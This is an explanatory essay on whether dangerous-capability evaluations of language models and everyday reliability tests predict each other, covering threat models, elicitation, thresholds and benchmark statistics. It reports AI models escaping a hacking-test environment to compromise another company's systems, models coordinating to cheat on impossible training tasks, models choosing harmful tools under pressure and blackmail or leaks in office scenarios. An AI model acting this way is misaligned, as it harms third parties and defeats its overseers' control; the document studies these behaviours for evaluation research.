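# Whether dangerous-capability evaluations and everyday reliability tests of AI inform each other

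## What each kind of test measures

Companies and outside laboratories run two broad kinds of test on large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, before and after release. Dangerous-capability evaluations check whether a model can do things that would help cause catastrophic harm, such as weapons work, serious hacking or acting on its own for long periods. Everyday tests measure how a model performs in ordinary use, including how often it invents facts (hallucination), whether it treats groups of people differently, how accurate it is in medicine or law, and whether it gives the same answer when asked the same question again.

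Developers release most major models with a "system card", a report on training and testing that often includes both kinds of result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the card for two models called Sol and Luna, reports hallucination results and health-advice scores alongside results from virology questions and hacking exercises. OpenAI tested safety in ordinary conversation, on subjects such as mental health, at the lowest reasoning setting, where the models do the least working-out before they answer, but tested capabilities at the maximum setting. It chose the lowest setting because that covers the vast majority of use, and the maximum to look for an upper bound on capabilities.

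The division also shows in what reviewers cover. The government-backed *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It kept a chapter on reliability but dropped bias, which the 2025 edition had included.

| Step | Dangerous-capability evaluation | Everyday testing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A threat model | The things people ask the product to do |
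| Test material | Stand-in tasks for the hard steps of the threat | A sample of ordinary requests |
| System under test | The model, with safeguards off where possible | The product as shipped |
| Effort | As much as the testers can manage | What an ordinary user would bring |
| Result | A score against a threshold | An average error rate |
| Decision | Whether to release, and with what protection | Whether to use the product, and where |

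### From threat model to threshold

A threat model describes who could cause what harm with a model, and by which steps. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno compares the harm to a gate and the actor's skill, money and equipment to a ladder. A state laboratory starts with most of the resources it needs and a novice with very few, so the same model can create very different levels of risk depending on who uses it. The evaluator has to work out which missing resources the model might supply and which, such as enriched uranium, it cannot.

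OpenAI's biology tests follow this pattern. For its "High" threshold, the actor is a novice and the harm is a known severe threat. OpenAI hypothesises that one of the main bottlenecks is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people learn at the bench and rarely write down. Nobody can responsibly test this by having novices make a pathogen, so OpenAI uses four sets of questions as stand-ins. They draw on practical laboratory knowledge, much of it about why experiments go wrong. For the higher "Critical" threshold, the actor is an expert, the suspected bottleneck is the design of novel pathogens, and the stand-ins are problems in protein and DNA design. In both cases, the choice of stand-in is a guess about the threat. If the real obstacle is obtaining materials, a high troubleshooting score matters less than it appears to.

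Next, the testers remove the safeguards where they can. Safeguards such as refusal training and filters stop a model from giving dangerous help, but they can also hide what the model knows. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one OpenAI model: one with the external filters off, one with no biological safeguards, and others with full production protection. The comparison also exposed a weakness in the protection, because an early variant with the filters off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request, as the production variants had done throughout. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies need to test a model before applying safety measures to measure the danger, and again afterwards to measure the protection.

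Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, for example, the model gets 16 trials at each scenario and passes if one succeeds. OpenAI still describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompting or longer runs could bring out more. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, that a test can prove that a model has a capability but can never prove that it lacks one.

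Finally, the developer compares the score with a threshold. One test has 350 virology questions from SecureBio, and a response earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, roughly the level that the top fifth of experts reach. Sol and Luna both scored above 31%. Each model met the threshold on three of the four "High" tests, so OpenAI treated both as High and released them with the safeguards it had built for the previous GPT-5.6 models.

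Other developers weigh the evidence differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 distinguishes CB-1 capabilities, which relate to existing chemical and biological weapons, from CB-2 capabilities, which relate to novel ones. Anthropic placed the model in CB-1 only, partly because several weaknesses still limited its ability to replace scarce human experts. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) notes that the big developers all tie deployment to thresholds but differ substantially in how they define and test them. Threshold results from different companies are therefore hard to compare.

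### From ordinary requests to an error rate

Everyday testing needs a good sample of ordinary use, not an attacker. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe an unusually direct way for OpenAI to get one. They take de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tools. The researchers use the share of replies showing each kind to forecast how often users will encounter it after release. The forecast holds best for the kinds of traffic sampled, which did not include business accounts, API traffic or conversations with attached files.

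Many everyday tests fall short of this ideal, often on purpose. OpenAI measures hallucinations on three sets of prompts where errors are likely: fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had flagged a mistake, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A grading model with web access checks the answers for false claims. On all three sets, Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced. This is good evidence of improvement on hard cases but poor evidence of how often an ordinary user will read something false, and OpenAI warns against using the figures to estimate that.

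Accuracy in a particular field is closer to what a prospective buyer needs. On HealthBench Professional, a test built around clinicians' uses, Sol scored 54.0 and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 38.4, after OpenAI corrected for longer answers tending to score higher. A hospital might decide from such evidence to let staff use the model to draft letters but not to check doses. No single threshold can settle that decision, because the harm from an error depends on the job. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) similarly notes that equal skill at classification has different significance in healthcare and in entertainment recommendations.

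### One biology question, scored for two purposes

Some questions are used in both kinds of test. ProtocolQA, a question set from the research organisation FutureHouse, is part of a benchmark of how well language models do biology research. Each question presents a common published laboratory procedure with a serious error added, along with the disappointing result, and the model has to suggest a fix. In an invented example of the same style, a student tries to copy a stretch of DNA by PCR, the standard method, but gets no copies because she set one temperature step far too high for the short guide strands to attach. The model would be given the procedure and the result and have to say what she should change.

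In a dangerous-capability evaluation, her problem stands in for the trouble a novice might have with something much more dangerous. OpenAI rewrote 108 ProtocolQA questions so that the model must write its own answer instead of choosing from a list, and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs to set a baseline. The threshold is 54%, and Sol reached 44.14%. A correct reply ("lower the temperature") brings the model closer to the threshold. A wrong reply is mildly reassuring, regardless of how confident the model was.

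Everyday testers would judge the same replies by how well they serve the student. They would count the correct answer as a success and the wrong answer as a failure. A confident wrong answer is worse than "I don't know", since she may spend a week acting on it. A refusal is a failure too, because she asked for nothing dangerous. The testers would also want to know whether she would get the same advice if she asked again tomorrow or worded the question differently.

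Refusals illustrate the difference. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) covers the October release of GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. It has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how it works) as OpenAI's general model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI changed only what it will answer and who may use it. Rosalind refused 9.4% of the biological-risk questions that OpenAI developed with the firm Gryphon Scientific, while Astra refused 29.2%. When OpenAI scored the most common reply from 32 attempts, Rosalind got 78.3% right and Astra 63.3%.

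OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, because safety training might hide what the model knows. Rosalind scores 85.0% with this adjustment, above the 80% threshold, and 78.3% without it. The higher score suits a decision about how much protection the model needs. But a refusal doesn't help a researcher, and she is unlikely to ask 32 times, so even 78.3% may overstate how useful the model is to her.

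### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do when it is helped to do its best. Propensity is what it tends to do when nobody steers it towards that behaviour. Rosalind and Astra have the same capabilities but different propensities. *Evaluated Properties*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), lists bias, honesty and toxicity among the propensities. It treats truthfulness as a mixture of capability and propensity, because the model must both know the fact and report it. A falling hallucination rate might therefore mean that the model has become more willing to say when it doesn't know, or only that it knows more.

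The two also behave differently in mathematical models of test results. For a capability, the usual formula is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this cannot work for propensities, where a model can have too much as well as too little. They multiply two such curves together:

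P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, b₁ and b₂ are the limits of an acceptable band, and A scales the peak to 1. Success is likely inside the band and becomes less likely on either side of it. One of their examples is the tendency to give answers one does not know. A model with too much of this tendency makes up answers, and one with too little withholds answers it could have given.

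The researchers also gave twelve models written instructions that pushed them towards or away from traits such as risk-taking. For most combinations of model and trait, the measured tendency followed the instructions closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more. So a propensity result describes a model together with its instructions, and may not hold if either changes.

Dangerous-capability evaluations usually measure what a model can do at its best, because in a misuse scenario the attacker supplies the bad intention and will keep trying until something works. Ordinary users don't try to extract peak performance and mostly get the model's default behaviour, so everyday reliability tests usually measure that instead.

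Some tests for catastrophic risk measure propensity, and some everyday tests measure capability. When the worry is that a model might cause harm on its own initiative, its tendencies matter as much as its abilities. OpenAI tested for such tendencies by simulating more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour (acting against what its developers or users intend) as Sol. Among everyday tests, HealthBench largely measures capability. Some benchmarks cover both dangerous and everyday uses. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports on 542 biology prompts, with separate scores for refusing hazardous requests and answering harmless ones. SecureBio saw one Anthropic model's score on the harmless prompts jump from about 37% to 57% in early November, a change that students would notice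 and that has little to do with what the model knows.

### Three claims about the connection

People who work on AI evaluation make three different claims about how the programmes relate, and all three could be partly right.

One argument is that dangerous-capability results provide little information about hallucination, bias or accuracy in a given field. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a successful demonstration proves a system has an ability, but not how often it would succeed or in what circumstances it would try. Williams and colleagues add that most tests before release cover too few uses, rely on prompts chosen for their difficulty, and are recognisable as tests. Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. These problems also affect much everyday testing, including hallucination tests built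 from difficult prompts. Part of the gap between test results and everyday reliability may therefore come from stress-testing in general, whatever the subject of the test.

Everyday tests can give early warning of catastrophic capability only if they are easier than the dangerous task and the model is trying to do well. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, observes that laboratories implicitly rely on low benchmark scores to justify safety. The reasoning is that a model that cannot pass a biology quiz can hardly help to build a bioweapon, so a rising quiz score would be a warning.

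A related case concerns behaviour rather than skill. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking evaluation broke out of their test environment and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. According to one timeline that Musheno cites, models in training had been coordinating to cheat on impossible tasks for weeks beforehand, and OpenAI had patched the immediate holes and carried on. The earlier cheating looks like a warning in hindsight, but it happened during training, and ordinary users might never have encountered it.

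The third, more modest claim is that the programmes can share methods and data even where their results diverge. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) gives an example from medicine, where problems found in ordinary use improved the tests done before approval. A US database of incidents with medical devices revealed failures that differed by race, and health officials used this evidence to write new guidance on who should take part in pre-approval trials. Similarly, ProtocolQA began as a research benchmark and became a test for dangerous capabilities.

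Dangerous-capability evaluations can also show how reliable a model is in ordinary use. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on demanding scientific problems to see how close it came to a weapons-related threshold. The model was strong at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work, which would matter to anyone using it for ordinary research. An exploratory biology test from OpenAI could yield similar evidence. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, explains that the model estimates the probability that each of 21 unpublished experiments will support a hypothesis. Testers can use these estimates to check calibration, meaning how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

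### When one result informs another

Whether these claims hold depends on what it means for one result to "inform" another. A better standard than correlation is that result X informs result Y if knowing X improves the prediction of Y beyond what a general capability score already gives. This improvement is X's incremental information. The general capability score is one number per model, computed from many benchmarks, that summarises the model's overall performance. Correlation alone is too weak a standard because stronger models tend to do better on most things, so a virology score and a tax-law score can rise together without either having any special bearing on the other.

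In symbols, let G be the general score, let g be the best prediction rule that uses G alone, and let f be the best rule that uses G and X together. Then X informs Y if

E[(Y − f(G, X))²] < E[(Y − g(G))²]

that is, if the average squared error falls once X is available. The comparison should use models that played no part in fitting the rules, because an extra variable nearly always improves the fit to old data.

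The invented scores below show how much difference this makes. The hallucination rate here is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

| Model | General capability score | Virology troubleshooting, % correct | Laboratory advice, % with errors | Hallucination rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 15 | 42 | 62 |
| B | 40 | 25 | 34 | 58 |
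| C | 60 | 30 | 32 | 48 |
| D | 60 | 40 | 24 | 52 |
| E | 80 | 45 | 22 | 40 |
| F | 80 | 55 | 14 | 40 |

The virology score correlates strongly with both errors in laboratory advice (almost −1) and the hallucination rate (about −0.91). Among models with the same general score, however, it helps a great deal in predicting laboratory errors but does not help predict hallucination. B scores ten points higher than A in virology, and its error rate in laboratory advice is eight points lower. The same is true of D against C and F against E. Hallucination does not follow this pattern, since B hallucinates less than A, D hallucinates more than C, and E and F are level.

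Romero-Alvarado and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind. They trained programs to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, first from 18 ratings of the abilities the question demands, then with ratings for three propensities added. Across twelve models, the added ratings slightly improved predictions on unfamiliar benchmarks, where prediction was harder, by 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On new questions from familiar benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance. The study covered ordinary question-answering, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show whether dangerous-capability evaluations and everyday reliability tests inform each other.

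The definition is deliberately strict, and it can make an easily run test seem less useful than it is. Someone who has no general score for a new model may learn a lot from a biology quiz, even if the quiz is little more than a rough measure of general capability.

It also matters whether Y is a capability or a propensity. One clean success is enough to establish a capability, so a model that breaks into a simulated network once in 16 trials can do it, despite the 15 failures. A propensity is how often a model does something under particular conditions, and estimating it takes many cases drawn from those conditions. The model that broke in once may have a success rate of only about 6%, which would make it a very unreliable tool. A 5% error rate in ordinary use, in turn, does not show how much the model could do with better tools and more attempts. On these definitions, a virology score is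 more likely to be informative about the accuracy of laboratory advice, which depends heavily on capability, than about bias, which is mostly a matter of propensity.

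## The general capability that drives many scores at once

TruthfulQA is an everyday reliability test with 817 questions that check whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a dangerous-capability evaluation that tests for knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. More capable models tend to get more answers right on both.

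*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, July 2024) measured how closely scores on a wide range of safety benchmarks follow general capability. The title is their term for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. The 26 chat models in the study are far behind today's, so the figures are out of date, but the method still works for any group of models.

### How to compute a general capability score

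Ren and colleagues started with a table of scores in which each row was a model and each column was one of 12 capability benchmarks. The benchmarks covered subjects such as school mathematics, common sense and medical exams. They rescaled each column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 so that benchmarks with more spread-out scores would not dominate.

Next, they ran a principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising many columns with a few weighted sums. The first principal component is the weighted sum on which the models differ most. Here it captured about 71% of the variation in the whole table, so one number per model could replace most of the information in the 12 benchmarks. With B for the rescaled table and PC₁ for the list of weights, the formula is

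capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

The scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

Finally, the researchers tested the same models on each safety benchmark and calculated the Spearman correlation between the safety scores and the capability scores. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers reversed a benchmark's scale where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

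For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks correlated at about 0.68 on average, and American students' maths results on two college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at about 0.82. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low.

| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Fewer misconceptions | +0.81 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Less reliance on stereotypes | −0.37 |
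| Sycophancy | Less repeating of the user's own views | −0.67 |
| RMS calibration error, reversed | Confidence closer to accuracy | +0.20 |
| WMDP biosecurity, reversed | Less hazardous biology knowledge | −0.875 |

The WMDP scale is reversed, so a lower score means more hazardous knowledge, and the correlation of −0.875 means that more capable models nearly always had more of it. The correlations for chemistry (−0.81) and cybersecurity (−0.86) were similar. The calibration figure is a correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, rather than with the capability score.

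Most of the strong correlations come from tests of what a model knows, including within ethics. Scores for recognising everyday moral considerations correlated with capability at +0.82, while scores for behaving well in text adventure games that reward ruthlessness correlated at −0.50. Ren and colleagues suggest that the difference between what a model knows and how it tends to behave may explain this, but warn against assuming so for any new benchmark without measuring it.

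BBQ, a bias benchmark, has two versions of each question. In the ambiguous version, the passage might mention that a teenager and a pensioner both rang a helpline, and the question might be which of them was bad with computers. The passage doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is that it can't be known, and a model that picks the pensioner has relied on a stereotype. The other version adds the missing fact to the passage, which makes it close to a reading test. Scores on this version correlate with capability at +0.77, and Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting them as a measure of safety.

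The choice of formula makes a similar difference to calibration. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true. It has two parts:

Brier score = squared calibration error + refinement

The Brier score has two parts. The first, calibration, is the squared gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. The second, refinement, is p(1 − p), where p is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as is one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. But the first model's refinement term is 0.24 and the second's is about 0.05. Lower is better, so the second model gets a much better Brier score because it is right more often. Across the chat models, Brier scores tracked MMLU accuracy closely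 (correlation 0.955). RMS calibration error leaves out refinement, which is why its correlation was only 0.20, though it was 0.39 on medical exam questions.

### Allowing for capability

A partial correlation is a way to check whether two tests have anything in common besides general capability. It estimates how closely results X and Y go together among models with the same capability score G:

r(XY·G) = [r(XY) − r(XG) · r(YG)] / √{[1 − r(XG)²] · [1 − r(YG)²]}

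Here r(XY) is the ordinary correlation between X and Y, and r(XG) and r(YG) are their correlations with G. The product r(XG) · r(YG) is the correlation we would expect between X and Y if capability were the only link. The numerator subtracts this product from the observed correlation, and the denominator rescales the result to run from −1 to 1.

Let X be accuracy on TruthfulQA and Y be hazardous biology knowledge, with the WMDP scale turned the right way round so that more knowledge is a higher number. Their correlations with capability are 0.81 and 0.875. Multiplying them gives

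0.81 × 0.875 ≈ 0.71

We would expect a correlation of 0.71 even if neither test helped predict the other once we knew the capability score. In that case, the numerator of the formula is 0.71 − 0.71 = 0, so the partial correlation is zero. The 0.71 alone therefore doesn't show that a misconceptions quiz can be used to warn of biological risk, or a biology evaluation to check truthfulness.

Suppose instead that the correlation were 0.80. The partial correlation would be (0.80 − 0.71) / 0.28, or about 0.32. Squaring this gives the share of the leftover variation in Y that X can account for, about 10%. This is a rough measure of the information X adds, but it describes the models already tested and may not hold for new ones. If the correlation were 0.60, the partial correlation would be about −0.39, meaning that among equally capable models, the more truthful ones tended to have less hazardous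 knowledge. We can't tell from the published figures which of these is right, because Ren and colleagues correlated each safety benchmark with capability but not with the other safety benchmarks.

For bias, the expected correlation is much weaker:

−0.37 × 0.875 ≈ −0.33

If capability were the only link, models with more hazardous biology knowledge would do slightly worse on ambiguous bias questions. The two published figures are consistent with any true correlation from about −0.78 to +0.12. A biology score would therefore be a poor guide to bias, even for someone who had no capability score.

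The sign of the expected correlation isn't dependable either. Ren and colleagues also tested 27 base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chat assistants. Most were earlier stages of the same chat models. Among the base models, capability correlated at +0.31 with the ambiguous bias score and at +0.925 with hazardous biology knowledge, so the expected correlation between those two was about +0.28. More hazardous knowledge would go with less bias in base models and more bias in chat models, because biology knowledge rose with capability in both groups while the bias result changed direction.

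### Why one component dominates

Later work with newer models and harder benchmarks has found the same broad pattern. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the data behind its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score per model. The first principal component captured about half of the variation in scores. Its weights were positive and fairly even across all the benchmarks, including those for graduate-level science, competition mathematics and programming, so a model that scored well on one usually scored well on the rest.

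Epoch AI tested whether any other components were real by comparing them with components from random data of the same shape. Only the second reached even borderline significance. It had high weights for tasks in which the model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights for video, visual reasoning and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so it was named "Claudiness". The five lowest were all from OpenAI.

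Many models had taken only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on the five most similar models. This is reasonable, but it may make the scores look more uniform than they are.

Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks in different categories, such as coding and mathematics, were correlated nearly as strongly as those in the same category.

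The dominant component has two possible explanations. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers fund work on all the abilities.

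Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but the two worlds have different implications for dangerous-capability evaluations and everyday reliability tests. Suppose a developer trains a model heavily on contract law and nothing else. In the deep world, its virology score would probably rise too, so a higher legal score could be an early sign of biological risk. In the contingent world, the virology score would not change, and a developer could produce an excellent legal assistant with little dangerous knowledge by leaving virology out of the training data.

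Epoch AI regards the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer tasks, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend large sums on specialised training data for particular industries, which might be stronger evidence, although that training might also improve performance elsewhere. One proposed test is to check whether scores on an unusual task that no model has been trained on correlate with general capability, but outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

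### Accuracy and hallucination rate

Whether hallucination, an everyday failure, declines as models become more capable depends on how testers count it, as the TruthfulQA results already suggest. When models chose from a list, their scores correlated with capability at +0.81. When they wrote their own answers and a grader checked only whether these were true, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of just +0.33, because a model can avoid saying anything false by saying very little. When the grader also considered whether the answers were informative, the correlation was +0.73.

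Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, separate the two things more fully. Their benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. The model works without web search or other tools, and its instructions say that it is better to admit ignorance than to give a wrong answer. A grading model then sorts the responses into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). Three measures follow:

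accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Accuracy measures how much the model knows, while the hallucination rate covers only the questions the model did not get right. The index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a model scores zero if it gives equal numbers of each or never answers.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39%, tied for the highest of any model, and a hallucination rate of 81%. The table converts the published results for four models into answers per 100 questions.

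| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | about 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small, cheap model, gave fewer than half as many correct answers as GPT-5, but also fewer than half as many wrong ones. GPT-5 and Grok 4 gave equally many correct answers and differed only in how often they guessed. Among models whose size is public, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. They also found that models with high scores on a general intelligence index did not reliably score well on the Omniscience Index.

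The gap remains in newer models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the benchmark's October 2026 version, lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, at 68%, with a net score (the new name for the index) of 46. These two figures imply about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but is not among the top three on net score, so its accuracy can't be much above 48%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Scores from the two versions can't be compared, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

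A test of hazardous knowledge is therefore likely to be informative about accuracy, but much less so about the hallucination rate. Capability still affects how many errors people see. If two models both have a hallucination rate of 50%, but one has an accuracy of 20% and the other 70%, they will give 40 and 15 wrong answers per 100 questions, respectively. The second is safer to rely on, even though it is no better at abstaining when it can't answer correctly.

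### Tests of what a model would do

General capability might be an even weaker predictor of whether a model will choose to do harm than of whether it will guess. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) examines this choice in four areas of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, where a model copies or spreads itself without permission. The model acts as an agent, working through a task with software tools. It has two tools that would each finish the job, one safe and the other harmful and against the rules. The instructions explain this and describe the damage the harmful tool would do.

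The researchers rigged the safe tool so that it always failed, with an error message that attributed the failure to the underlying system. They then sent the model up to 12 increasingly insistent messages about, for example, a deadline or a shortage of money. Combining 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure gave 5,874 tasks. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a propensity score of 79.0%, where a higher score means choosing the harmful tool more often. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tools had innocent-sounding names, although the warnings about their consequences stayed the same.

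Sehwag and colleagues conclude that general capability is "largely decoupled" from this propensity. The test's design makes this result more likely, because the harmful tool takes no skill to use. Outside the test, a model would also need the ability to carry out the harmful act, which does depend on capability. The scores also don't show how often a deployed model would misbehave, because ordinary users rarely block every safe option and keep up the pressure.

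*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of incremental information. This audit re-ran four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what other agents did and labels them safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent ignores malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful multi-step tasks. Only five models completed AgentDojo, too few to analyse, but 18 completed the other three.

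The three benchmarks ranked those 18 models quite differently. The table shows four of the models, and a higher score means a safer model. The R-Judge column gives specificity, the share of harmless records that the model correctly called safe.

| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
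| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm and last on R-Judge specificity. Its AgentHarm result may partly reflect a lack of skill, because the benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. If the model became more skilled, its safety score could fall even if it were no more willing to do harmful tasks.

R-Judge has its own scoring problem, because its usual measure, F1, can favor a program that labels every record "unsafe". F1 combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. The program gets an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge that share is 52.7%, so the program scores 0.690. That is higher than five of the 21 models with usable results, even though those five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

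Wang and colleagues then checked whether the safety scores were related to three other outcomes: success at simulated customer-service tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional office scenarios, and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). To allow for general knowledge, as measured by MMLU and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), they ranked the models on everything, removed the part of each ranking that they could predict from those two scores, and correlated what was left. The brackets give 95% intervals, which they obtained by resampling the companies that made the models.

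| Safety score | Customer-service success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity | −0.09 (−0.62 to +0.41) | +0.37 (−0.16 to +0.74) | −0.11 (−0.73 to +0.56) |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 (−0.28 to +0.62) | +0.28 (−0.30 to +0.57) | +0.21 (−0.36 to +0.67) |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 (−0.79 to +0.23) | +0.13 (−0.39 to +0.59) | +0.72 (+0.17 to +0.97) |

The customer-service column matters most here because it compares safety tests with everyday performance. General knowledge alone had a correlation of +0.60 with success, and none of the safety scores detectably improved on it. But the intervals are so wide that the study could easily have missed a useful relationship. With this many models, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.62, and a lower chance of detecting a weaker one.

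The one clear link is between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance, which both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. This result also depends on which models are included. Two models had no valid AgentHarm result, and the interval would include zero under favourable assumptions about their safety.

Wang and colleagues describe all of this as exploratory. They wrote down their plans before each stage, but they planned the later stages after seeing earlier results. They also ran each model only once per benchmark.

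They also found large differences between models with similar general knowledge. Among the more knowledgeable models in a larger group tested later, the share of decisions that avoided blackmail and leaking ranged from 1% to 100%, and jailbreak resistance ranged from 0.45 to 0.99 on a scale of 0 to 1. After adjusting for knowledge, they found that a model's developer was strongly associated with both its misbehaviour in the office scenarios and its resistance to jailbreaks. The study can't show why, but training choices are an obvious possible cause, and a general capability score would not measure them.

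### A virology test is also a test of accuracy in virology

The links described so far are statistical, but sometimes the two kinds of test measure the same thing. The clearest case is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions that OpenAI uses as a stand-in for the laboratory problems a novice would face. A vaccine researcher whose virus won't grow in culture has many of the same problems, so the score is direct evidence of how accurate the model is in her field.

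Everyday tests can also provide evidence about dangerous capabilities. If a company improves its model's advice to virologists and confirms the improvement with an everyday test of practical questions, the result is also evidence that the model's dangerous capabilities have increased. The company may not need a separate evaluation to know that it should reassess the risk.

Even within virology, the score needs careful interpretation. Partly correct responses earn nothing, so a model that scores 40% may still give useful partial help on many of the other questions. The score also treats a confident mistake the same as an admission of ignorance, so the hallucination rate is unknown. The researcher may also be using a lower reasoning setting than OpenAI's testers did, and the released product may refuse her question.

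A virology result is less specific evidence about a neighbouring field such as medicine. In the 2024 data, general capability correlated at 0.90 with medical exam scores and at 0.875 with hazardous biology knowledge, so it alone would produce a correlation of about 0.78 between the two. (The 0.90 is somewhat inflated because the medical exam was one of the 12 benchmarks in the capability score.) Biology and medicine may well share something beyond general capability, but a hospital that wants good medical advice from a model could get most of the same information from a general capability score, and much more from a test of the medical tasks it has in mind.

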